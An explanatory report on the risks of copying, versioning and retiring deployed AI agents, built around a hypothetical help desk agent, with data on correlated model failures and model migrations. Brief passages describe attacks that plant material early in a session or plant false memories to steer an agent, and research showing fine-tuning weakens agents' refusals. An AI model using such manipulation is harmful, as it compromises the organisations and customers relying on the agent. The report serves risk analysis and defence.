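# Copies, versions and retirement of deployed AI agents: the risks and the controls

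## What a deployed agent is made of, and what counts as a copy, a version or a retirement

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to answer staff questions, update sales records or sort incoming email. In a survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey in June and July 2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents (cited in Staufer, Feng and colleagues, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 2026).

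A deployed agent rarely stays as its maker left it. A colleague can export it and adapt it for another team, or the hosting platform can replace the model it runs on. Its maker can leave the company while the agent keeps running. Any of these events can remove a safeguard, so an organisation needs to know which agents it runs, where each one came from and who can switch it off. This requires more precise terms than everyday speech provides. Much of the detail below comes from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, which describes how their products should work and is weaker evidence of how customers use them.

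### A help desk agent and its parts

In a February 2026 post, Microsoft's Defender security researchers described a type of help desk agent that, in their experience, many organisations have. An employee on the support team built it, gave it simple instructions and connected it to a company database so that it could look up customer information. This employee is the agent's maker, the person who builds an agent on a platform, often without being a professional developer. The post deals mainly with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents with little or no code.

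Six parts make up the configuration of such an agent: the model, the instructions, the tools, the credentials and permissions, the memory, and the surrounding code. The place where the agent runs adds further limits from outside. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, gives a formal version. At time t, the configuration is a pair (θ_t, Σ_t). Here θ_t stands for the model's parameters, and Σ_t for what developers build around the model:

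- p_t, the instructions
- m_t, the memory mechanisms and their rules for retrieval and updating
- T_t, the set of tools and their interfaces
- g_t, control logic such as routing or safety constraints

A separate symbol, X_t, stands for the temporary state of a run, such as a half-finished plan. Credentials have no symbol of their own, although they determine what a deployed agent can access.

Each component can change while the others stay fixed. In one experiment, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) took an existing harness called Pi (a harness is the code that runs a model in a loop and passes on its tool calls), replaced Pi's standard instructions and tools with fixed ones, and then varied only the text in the agent's memory. Every model saw the same ten search results in every condition.

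**Model.** The provider trains the model and decides how long to offer it. Almost all of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. Microsoft explains that in Copilot Studio the maker picks a model from a menu, administrators can block external or experimental models, and Microsoft periodically upgrades the default. Someone who copies the help desk agent copies only the name of its model, because the model itself stays with the provider.

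The maker normally writes an agent's **instructions**, though some platforms supply part of the text. Users of HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, fill in a prompt template that HubSpot provides. Instructions are plain text, so anyone who can read them can copy them, and a single edit is enough to change them.

**Tools and connectors.** The help desk agent reaches the customer tables through a tool that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside systems. Of the 30 indexed agents, 20 support MCP. The maker chooses the tool, another team may run the system behind it, and administrators can limit which tools makers may use. Makers can copy a tool's settings from one agent to another without copying the rest of the agent. Both agents then connect to the same database.

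A **credential** is a password, key or token that lets an agent use another system. By default, tools in Microsoft's Copilot Studio use the credentials of whoever is talking to the agent, but a maker can switch a tool to the maker's own credentials unless an administrator has restricted that option. If the maker pastes a key into the agent's logic, the key goes wherever the logic goes, unlike a key kept in a separate secret store.

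An agent's memory can change without anyone editing the agent, because users and the agent itself add to it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts more than remembered facts as lasting state. It includes open tasks, permissions, the conditions that trigger the agent to act unprompted, and commitments the agent has already made to the outside world. If a help desk agent has promised a customer a refund, for example, deleting its memory would not cancel the promise. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving such state than to governing it or giving it up.

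The **surrounding code** links an agent's other parts. On a hosted platform, the platform company controls this code, and makers cannot take it with them. Of the 30 indexed agents, 23 are fully closed. The developers of the other seven have published their framework or harness, so outsiders can copy and alter it.

**Place.** Every Copilot Studio agent runs inside what Microsoft calls an environment, where administrators set policies on data, security and sharing. These policies belong to the environment, so an agent moved to another one comes under that environment's rules, which may be looser.

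Staufer and colleagues describe an agent deployed on an enterprise platform as a joint product of the platform and the business user. Neither fully controls or can see into the other's contribution, so a person who duplicates an agent can usually reproduce only some of its parts.

### Instances, versions and copies

An instance is one running occurrence of a configuration. If the company starts the same help desk agent for two offices, it has two instances of one agent.

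A version is one state of the configuration in a sequence of changes. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for professional developers, each version is a snapshot that nobody can alter, and Microsoft specifies that even a single edit to the prompt creates a new one. The agent keeps the same identity and web address across versions. Its owner decides which version runs at that address, so two employees who call it a week apart may get different behaviour. A change of model also creates a new version as defined here, even if the platform made the change and the maker edited nothing.

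A copy is a second agent made from all or part of another agent's configuration. Unlike a version, it has its own identity. When a Foundry user creates a new agent from an existing agent's instructions, tools and model settings, Microsoft gives the new agent its own identity and address, even though its definition is initially identical to the original's.

People use the word "copying" for three different operations, which leave the original's owner with very different amounts of control.

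*Running more instances of a managed configuration.* A company that wants a help desk agent in every department can create them all from one template. In Microsoft's identity system, Entra, this template is called an agent identity blueprint. Administrators can set access policies on the blueprint that apply to every identity created from it, and if they disable the blueprint, none of those identities can authenticate. The identities have no credentials of their own and obtain their access tokens through the blueprint. Agents from one blueprint mainly share identity and access settings, so their instructions can differ. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025) applies a similar idea to agent definitions by letting developers use one agent component in several workflows without duplicating it. In both designs, someone can change or disable a central object.

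Exporting an agent and importing it elsewhere creates an independent duplicate. In Microsoft Teams, one team can export an agent to a file, and a second team can import the file and edit the result. Later corrections to the first team's agent do not reach the second unless somebody repeats the transfer. The duplicate is also often incomplete. When a maker moves a Copilot Studio agent between environments, Microsoft includes the instructions but may leave out custom topics and knowledge sources if the platform stores them separately. The person who imports the agent must set up user authentication again and publish the agent before sharing it.

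Other formats carry more. Letta's *Agent File (.af)*, an open format from a company that makes software for agents with memory, stores the instructions, memory blocks, full message history, tool source code and model name in one file. Letta claims that the file holds everything needed to recreate the exact same agent, but the format does not yet support archival memory, and the export blanks out secrets. A duplicate of the help desk agent in this format would include its old conversations with customers, but it could not open the customer database until someone supplied a credential.

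*Reconstructing an agent from its text.* A former employee, or a stranger who has found the help desk agent's instructions online, could paste them into another platform and choose a model and tools. This requires no access to the original agent, and the original platform would not normally record it. Published harnesses make this easier by supplying the surrounding code. The reconstruction lacks the original's credentials, private data and accumulated memory, but it keeps working if the original is disabled. The more of the original's behaviour came from the text, the more closely the reconstruction will match it.

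### Owners, dormant agents and ownerless agents

The owner is the person or team currently accountable for the agent. At first this may be the support employee who made it, but the role can pass to somebody else. In Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, an "owner" is a technical administrator, and a "sponsor" is the businessperson accountable for the agent's purpose and lifecycle. Our use of "owner" is closer to Microsoft's "sponsor".

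If the support team stops using the help desk agent but leaves it published, the agent becomes dormant, but anyone with access can still call it. One of Microsoft's detection queries for security teams looks for published agents that have been inactive for 30 days. If the owner leaves the company and nobody takes over, the agent becomes ownerless, which Microsoft calls "orphaned". The two conditions are independent, so a whole department may rely every day on an agent that nobody is accountable for.

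### The lifecycle of an agent

Platforms name the stages of an agent's life in different ways, but five states cover most of them.

| State | What it means for the help desk agent | Event that moves it there |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The maker is building or changing it | Someone creates or edits the agent |
| Approved | A reviewer has accepted this version | The maker submits it and the reviewer agrees |
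| Published | Its intended users can find and call it | The maker or an administrator releases it |
| Deprecated | It may still run, but the company is steering users away from it | The owner or an administrator decides to end its use |
| Retired | Nobody can run it, and it has no access to other systems | The owner or an administrator shuts it down and removes its access |

The order is not fixed. Many platforms let a maker go straight from draft to published, which is how the help desk agent could go live with no review. An edit can also return an agent to an earlier stage. On 9 April 2026, AWS (2026) announced a preview of AWS Agent Registry, a catalogue of a company's agents and tools. Each record has one of five statuses: draft, pending approval, approved, rejected or deprecated. According to InfoQ (2026), any update to a record returns it to draft, so the publisher must submit it again.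 This keeps unreviewed changes out of the catalogue but makes more work for teams that update their agents often. However, administrators can turn on automatic approval, which approves submitted records with no human check.

In this registry, approving a record also publishes it, because approval makes the record visible in search. AWS's *Key capabilities* explains that deprecation removes it from search again. Neither approval nor deprecation starts or stops the agent itself. AWS's *Curating the registry* tells curators to deprecate a record once the resource has been decommissioned or superseded, so shutdown is a separate task. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft recommends a deprecation phase in which administrators limit an unused agent's availability and assess the impact before assigning it a new owner or deleting it. Deprecation is therefore reversible, while retirement, the planned end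 of an agent's use, should not be.

### Retiring a model and retiring an agent

Model providers use the same words for models rather than agents. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sorts the company's models into active, legacy, deprecated and retired. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models, so retirement in this sense ends public access to a model without destroying it. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026.

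How a model's retirement affects an agent depends on who manages the connection between them. If the company's own programmers wrote the help desk agent and fixed the model's name in its code, the agent stops answering on the day the provider retires that model, but its database credential stays valid until someone cancels it. On a managed platform, the agent usually carries on with a different model. When Microsoft retired GPT-4o in Copilot Studio for most customers in October 2025, it automatically upgraded their agents to GPT-4.1, though makers could change a setting to keep the old model for 30 more days. Moveworks similarly told customers of its agent-building product in *Model Update* (2026) that it had already moved their agents from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and that they didn't need to do anything. In this report, those agents count as new versions, even though their makers did not create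 them.

The dates can also differ, because a platform may drop a model long before the provider does. Anthropic set 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the platforms it operates. Microsoft planned to start moving Copilot Studio agents off the same model on 30 May, with one possible deferral to 30 June, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Anthropic announced its date on 30 September, four months after the migration was due to begin, so a maker who watched only Anthropic's retirement notices would have had no warning of the migration.

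Retiring the help desk agent, by contrast, leaves its model in service for everyone else. The company has to deal with the parts it controls: the credentials, the memory, the link to the customer database and any copies. Deleting the visible product may leave some of these in place. In Foundry's older publishing system, for example, deleting a published agent application does not delete the agent versions behind it.

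## Why copies of a well-designed agent can be unsafe

Suppose a company's security team reviews the help desk agent and approves it, and the sales department then imports a copy. The copy has the same instructions and the same model, so the sales team may assume that the approval covers it too. The argument that it does not has four steps:

1. A safety review examines one configuration, with certain permissions, users and surroundings.
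2. Whether the agent is safe depends on how all of these work together.
3. A copy keeps some of them and changes others.
4. The review therefore does not carry over to the copy unless someone checks that the changes make no difference.

This is a limited conclusion. The copy may well be safe, but the review of the original has not shown that it is.

### Why the surroundings matter to a review

A copy of a safe agent can be unsafe if different people can use it. For example, a help desk agent might be instructed to give the full customer record to anyone who asks, and might open the customer database with a shared key. This does no harm in the support team, because everyone who can use the agent is allowed to see those records anyway. But if the sales department shares its copy with outside contractors, that copy will leak customer data to them, even though its instructions have not changed.

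Security testers have found that examining an agent's parts separately can miss failures. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* draws on a year of exercises by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. In one type of failure, an attacker plants material early in a session that distorts the agent's later steps without triggering a safety control at any of them. According to the red team, evaluating the model alone will not reveal such failures, and testers have to run complete tasks on the assembled system. The post shows that these failures occur but gives no counts. A reviewer who knows only that a copy consists of approved parts does not know how those parts behave together. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to versions in *AgentHub*, where they propose a registry that ties every record of test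 evidence to one version of an agent.

An agent's users and data change every week even if nobody copies it, so a review that held only under the exact original conditions would soon lapse. Reviewers can deal with this by writing down the conditions they relied on, such as which data the agent may read and who may use it. Much of the original review then still applies to a copy that stays within those conditions. If they record only "approved", nobody can check whether a copy meets the conditions.

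### What travels with a copy and what stays behind

The details depend on the platform and the method of copying, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Part or safeguard | Does it usually travel? | Consequence for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes | It follows rules written for another team |
| Tool settings | Often | It may reach systems it does not need |
| Keys pasted into the agent's logic | Yes | It has the original's access |
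| Undiscovered flaws | Yes, if the affected part travels | It can fail in the same way |
| Owner | No | Someone has to take on responsibility for it |
| Approval | No | It needs its own check |
| Monitoring | No | Someone has to set up alerts and logs again |
| Later fixes | No | Someone has to apply each one separately |

Microsoft has a command that copies an agent from Microsoft 365 Copilot, where employees build simple agents, into Copilot Studio. Microsoft says the command copies the name, description, instructions and suggested prompts, along with any websites and SharePoint folders that the agent uses as knowledge, but not embedded files, emails or connections to other company data. As with an exported agent, later updates to the original do not reach the copy. Administrators manage the two agents in different admin centres with separate sharing controls, so a limit set for the original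 may not apply to the copy.

Copying an agent can also improve its oversight. Microsoft presents Copilot Studio's version history, usage monitoring and stricter data policies as reasons to copy an agent there. The original stays available until someone deletes it, so a company that makes a copy gets the full benefit only if it also deals with the original.

Copilot Studio leaves out comments attached to individual topics or steps when a maker exports an agent, a loss that is easy to overlook. If the maker of the help desk agent had left a comment explaining why one step must never run on accounts under investigation, the sales team would receive the step without the explanation.

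Keys pasted into an agent's logic cause a different problem, because copying the agent copies them too. Microsoft lists these hard-coded credentials among the ten common misconfigurations in its February 2026 post. Makers often paste them in while building or debugging and then forget to remove them. Anyone who can view the agent's definition can read such a key, and the organisation's routine for replacing keys does not cover it. Each copy adds another place where someone can find the key. If several copies use the same key, the database's logs may not show which of them made a request. Cancelling the key cuts off every copy at once, including those nobody knew about, but the original stops working too.

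In the same post, Microsoft warns that copied MCP tool settings could give the sales department's copy access to the customer database, even if that copy only drafts emails. Microsoft does not say how common either problem is.

An agent built with a copied component inherits that component's flaws. *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a security flaw in a small example program from Anthropic that connects agents to a database. By the time Anthropic archived the program's repository on 29 May 2025, developers had copied it more than 5,000 times. Anthropic told Trend Micro that the flaw was out of scope because the code was an archived demonstration, and no patch was planned. Trend Micro concludes that thousands of agents now contain the flaw. The number of copies does not establish this, since many developers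 copy a repository without ever using it, and Anthropic had labelled the code unsuitable for production.

*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares 137,470 public skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, often with code, that developers can add to agents. The researchers found that 66.8% of the skills closely resembled at least one other, and that 95% of the matching pairs came from different authors. They also found code patterns associated with security weaknesses, such as passwords written into the code, in 938 skills. These had 16,587 links to similar skills, but the second skill contained the same pattern in only 16% of the links. A flaw in one skill is therefore a reason to inspect similar skills, though most of them may not have it. Resemblance also does not prove copying, since two authors can write similar skills independently. Many of the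 flagged skills were security testing tools that contained such code on purpose.

### How many flawed copies remain after a repair

A company that discovers a flaw in the help desk agent has to find the copies and fix each one. A simple model shows how the result depends on both tasks. Let *n* be the number of copies with the flaw, *c* the share of them that the company knows about, and *s* the share of known copies that it successfully fixes. The company repairs *ncs* copies, so the number still flawed is

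*n*(1 − *cs*)

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 flawed copies (*n* = 200) and the fix always works (*s* = 1). If the company knows of 90% of the copies (*c* = 0.9), 20 remain flawed. If it knows of only half, 100 remain flawed. Imperfect repair has the same effect as imperfect knowledge, because only the product of *c* and *s* matters. If the company knows of 90% of the copies and fixes 80% of those, 56 remain flawed.

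Even 20 flawed copies can create a substantial risk. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing in any month, independently of the others. The probability that a single copy fails at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, which one team could reasonably tolerate in its own agent. Across the whole company there are 20 × 12 = 240 chances for a failure, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^240, or about 91%.

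A company that searches only for exact duplicates will miss every copy that someone has edited. Zhu and colleagues found that, among skills with the same name, 97% of the matching pairs were modified variants and 3% were identical. One skill containing code for taking remote control of a computer had 22 closely related skills, 21 of them from other authors. Eight of the related skills contained similar code. A store that removed only the flagged skill would have left those eight in place.

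A fix may also exist without reaching the people who need it. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) gives the timeline for a flaw in another of Anthropic's example database connectors. The connector was supposed to give agents read-only access to a database, but the flaw let them change it. An engineer at Datadog, a monitoring and security company, reported the problem with a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, a software company that maintained its own copy of the connector, received the patch on 9 April and released a corrected version the same day. Anthropic corrected the code in its repository on 29 May but did not release a new package. In August, the flawed package still had about 21,000 downloads a week. Automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly, so this figure is not a count of working installations. But the case shows that a copy can be safer than its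 original, and that correcting the source code does not help people who install the old package.

Microsoft's red team recommends listing every component of each deployed agent, including prompt templates and tool descriptions, and pinning each external component to a specific version. A company that learns of a flawed connector can then look up which agents contain it. This raises *c*, but only for agents already listed.

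### Why copies tend to fail together

The 91% figure assumes that the 20 copies fail independently. Copies of one agent usually share a model, many of their instructions and the flaw itself, so one event can affect many of them at once. That event might be an unusual date format, a change in a database or a malicious email sent to every department.

At the opposite extreme, all 20 copies fail on the same trigger, which has a 1% chance of occurring each month. The chance of at least one failure during the year falls from 91% to 11%, but any failure now involves all 20 copies. The expected number of failures is 2.4 a year in both cases. Correlation therefore makes incidents rarer but larger, which is worse for a company that could cope with one faulty help desk agent but not with 20 at once.

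Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general formula. If *N* agents each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents, *N*, grows, but the second stays the same. To estimate the second term, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. The variance of that part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below about 0.010.

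In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when company and architecture were held constant.

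These averages compare different models, whereas copies of an agent often run on the same one. The closest case in the study is a pair of closely related Meta models, one of which can also process images. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Copies running on the same model would probably agree about as often if given identical inputs, although models usually generate answers with some randomness. Copies with different memories or instructions may answer differently.

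Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected open-ended answers from 38 models and compressed the answers of two models together. The more the combined file shrinks, the more patterns the two models share. They tested all 703 pairs on ten separate benchmarks and corrected for the agreement on wrong answers expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Comparing pairs by how similar their answers were in meaning did not show this difference. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, so two agents that phrase their answers differently may still fail on the same questions. Tieman and Markou argue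 that people who compare agents should compare their whole configurations, including memory and tools, but their experiment used models without either.

Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market, which is the closest experiment to a population of copies. They varied the proportion of traders that were agents running on one model, while the remaining traders placed random orders. When the agents received mixed commentary on the market, they moved the price closer to the asset's true value. In another condition, every agent received the same eight false comments each round, claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors then grew as agents replaced random traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when every trader was an agent. The researchers tested three models with three runs per condition, and the false comments included an explicit instruction to trade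 on the lower value. The experiment therefore shows how one bad input can mislead a whole population, but gives little evidence of how often this would happen in a workplace.

Shared errors matter most when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents on the same base model can all fail on the same input and give matching answers, which people may mistake for confirmation. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that build portfolios by different methods, and warns that a shared model could turn those methods into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several families, along with conventional programs that do not use a language model.

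The evidence for mixing models is uneven. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies agreed less than models from the same company, but the difference was modest. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider, although their seven models form only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a small effect. In both studies, more capable models made more similar errors. A company that replaces one leading model with another may therefore reduce shared errors less than it expects.

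### The case for identical copies under central management

The best objection to this argument is that uniformity makes agents easier to control. If 200 departments use the same centrally managed help desk agent, the company can test one configuration thoroughly, correct it once and withdraw it with one decision. If each department builds its own agent instead, the company must review 200 sets of instructions, each with its own flaws.

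Some platforms already support this arrangement. When an employee shares an agent in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, recipients can use it but not edit it. According to UT Austin's guide *Creating Agents with M365 Copilot (Copilot Studio Lite)*, owners click "Update" to send changes to all users. These users share one agent, so there are no separate copies to find. Blueprints in Microsoft's Entra give similar central control over the access of many separate agents. In the repair model, *c* and *s* are then both close to 1, and almost no flawed agents remain.

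The advantage can be large. In the earlier example, each of the 200 flawed copies has a 1% monthly chance of failure. If the company manages all 200 centrally, discovers the flaw after one month and fixes them at once, it can expect two failures in total. If the copies are independent and it can find and fix only half of them at that point, it can expect two failures in the first month and 11 more over the rest of the year. Correlation between failures does not change these expected numbers. The inputs are again illustrative, and they assume that the fix works.

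Under central management, a mistake at the centre reaches everyone. Pautsch and colleagues warn that if many agents depend on one base agent, its failure or compromise could spread widely. Withdrawing an agent can also do damage. They cite the left-pad incident, in which removing one trivial package from a public software library disrupted thousands of projects. The argument about reviews also applies to managed agents. If one department gives the shared agent access to payroll data, a test without that access does not cover the new risk.

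The objection holds for copies that remain under one owner's control, as long as their permissions and users stay within what the reviewers tested. It is strongest for flaws that cause small, reversible errors, because the company has time to notice and correct them. It fails for exported or reconstructed copies, because the original's owner can't update or stop them, even if their text is identical. Each department that takes such a copy needs to review and repair it itself.

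Variety is worth its extra cost where a single trigger could cause serious harm before anyone can react, or where one agent checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the same company as the grader. A company that uses a second copy of the help desk agent to check the first copy's answers should expect a similar problem, even if it manages both copies perfectly.

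## How an agent changes from one version to the next

The help desk agent can also come to differ from the version reviewers approved without anyone copying it. Someone may rewrite a line of its instructions, another team may change the database it queries, or the provider may replace its model. Each change creates a new version, and the earlier review does not automatically cover it, just as it does not cover a copy.

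| Change | Who can make it | Does the owner learn of it? | Earlier tests that no longer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited instructions | The maker and anyone else with editing rights | Usually, if the platform records edits | Tests of any behaviour the text guides, which is most of it |
| New or changed tool | The maker, or the team that runs the system behind the tool | Often not, if the change is behind the tool | Tests of what the agent can reach, and of tasks that use the tool |
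| Fine-tuning | Whoever has training access to the model | Yes, if the owner's company ordered it | All tests of the old model, including tests of refusals |
| Accumulated memory | Users, the agent itself and outsiders whose messages it stores | Rarely | Tests that began with an empty or older memory |
| Replaced model | The provider or the platform | Usually, but sometimes only afterwards | All tests |

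### Edited instructions and changed tools

It is hard to change one behavior of an agent by editing its instructions without affecting others. If the maker adds "keep answers short", the help desk agent may also drop the warning it used to attach to advice about refunds. Even rewording that keeps the meaning the same can change how a model behaves. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes work by Dong and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o followed instructions less accurately when they paraphrased its prompts. A maker who tests only whether the agent follows the changed sentence will miss these effects.

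The place where a company keeps an agent's instructions can also change. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers who store instructions as reusable prompts on OpenAI's platform have to move them into their own code by 30 November 2026. The wording can stay the same, but the developers then have to keep their own record of later edits.

A new tool gives the agent new ways to do harm. If the maker adds a tool that pays refunds, tests of the old version don't show when the agent will pay one. The team behind an existing tool can also change it without changing the agent. For example, if the database team changes its tool to return closed accounts along with open ones, the help desk agent keeps its version number, and its owner may find out only from wrong answers. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of current agent registries,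 because published agents can keep serving users without being retested when the models and tools they use change.

### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a company's own examples, such as a year of solved support tickets. The company that ordered the training may not know that the model now also behaves differently on requests that have nothing to do with support.

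Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), later work building on their paper found that the choice of harmless examples matters. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same problem in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned both on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. Both models became substantially less safe, although the drop was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

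*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides the most direct evidence for agents. Researchers fine-tuned several models on harmless agent tasks, such as navigating websites, and then gave them harmful ones. The agents became better at legitimate tasks but also more likely to carry out harmful ones. On RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky coding tasks, fine-tuning raised the rate at which agents completed harmful tasks by 28% and lowered the refusal rate by 17%. The problem also appeared in closed models, whose parameters the provider keeps private.

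*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) presents contrary evidence. It criticizes earlier studies for defining safety as refusing harmful requests, because an agent can also do damage while carrying out a legitimate one. For example, a help desk agent that a manager asks to merge duplicate customer records might delete the wrong ones. The researchers used ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks in which one model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness. They expected helpfulness training to make agents much less safe, as it had in chat studies, but concluded that the effects of safety training may persist through it.

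Both findings can be true, because an agent may become more willing to help with a harmful request while staying careful with an ordinary one. A company that fine-tunes its help desk agent needs to test it on both kinds of request, and the refusal results from before the fine-tuning are the first it should distrust.

Fine-tuning also makes an agent depend on one model staying available. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, and will run existing fine-tuned models only until it retires their base models. A company that loses its fine-tuned model after that date cannot train a replacement through the same service.

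### Accumulated memory

A change to an agent's memory leaves no edit to review and usually brings no new version number. Ding and colleagues describe how stored information can come to steer an agent. For example, a saved preference may set the default options of a tool call, or an old summary may outweigh new evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. An attacker can plant a false memory in one ordinary conversation, and it may take effect long after the conversation ends.

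Agents can lose information too. When a conversation grows too long, agent software compresses the earlier part, and *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that standing constraints can disappear in the process. If a manager tells the help desk agent in the morning never to contact a certain customer directly, the agent may no longer have that instruction by the afternoon.

A test that starts from an empty memory measures the agent as it was on its first day. To test how it behaves now, testers have to run it with a copy of its current memory and record the date of that copy with the result. Ding and colleagues propose a pilot test that scores how well an agent updates and recovers its stored state, rather than how well it answers. Their trial showed that current memory software does not expose all the information such a test needs.

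### A replaced model

Replacing the model affects everything else in the configuration, because the model interprets the instructions, the memory and the output of the tools. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave early large-scale evidence that OpenAI's commercial models behave differently from one dated release to the next. They compared average results on whole tasks, while Xu and Wu looked at individual questions and found changes that don't show up in averages.

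Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, researchers put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name in each request. They asked each model every question 50 times, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They counted a change on a question as reliable if the share of correct answers rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points between models and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. As a check, they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, and the same procedure found no reliable changes.

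| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
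| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even the upgrades that raised the average score made the models reliably worse on 4% to 8% of the questions. These shares would probably be lower for routine work, since Xu and Wu chose tests that the models neither always passed nor always failed. They also asked the models single questions without tools, whereas an agent makes many decisions in a row.

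The decline in following instructions was almost entirely in format. The official scoring program has a strict mode and a loose mode that ignores some surface differences. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. A person reading the help desk agent's answer might not notice such a difference, but a program that feeds the answer into the customer database may reject it.

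*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar problems in a small manual test of several Claude models. Some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote one function in JavaScript instead of Python. Functions for database queries and logins stayed largely stable.

A new model may also change when an agent asks a person for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident models had to be before they acted alone. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of two Qwen models by 25. The researchers could not predict these differences from size or architecture. They compared models of different sizes rather than successive versions, but providers do recommend switching between sizes. If a help desk agent either approves refunds or passes them to a supervisor, a shift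 this large would change who makes most of the decisions. The researchers could correct the behaviour, but an owner would have to measure it to know that it needed correcting.

### The end of GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex

Many OpenAI customers had no choice about moving from GPT-5.5 to a newer model. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, OpenAI planned to withdraw GPT-5.5 on 14 October 2026 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex for everyone who signs in through a subscription. OpenAI pointed Codex users to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Developers who call GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API could keep using it.

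The two groups also got different amounts of warning. Jin (2026), in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, reported on 17 September that GPT-5.5 would be removed from ChatGPT on 14 October, 27 days later. For generally available API models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster.

An agent that called GPT-5.5 through the API could therefore keep running unchanged. On 1 December, TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) still gave no API shutdown date for the model.

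For a Codex agent under a subscription, someone had to find every place that named the old model. In August, when it withdrew GPT-5.4 from Codex, OpenAI had told customers in its release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026), to update workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Vaughan (2026) warns in *GPT-5.4 Retires from Codex on 31 August*, a guide for Codex users, that a project's settings override a developer's own defaults. A developer who changes only the defaults may therefore leave the old name in place. Scheduled tasks take their model from the configuration when they run, so an outdated name may cause no trouble until the nightly job starts.

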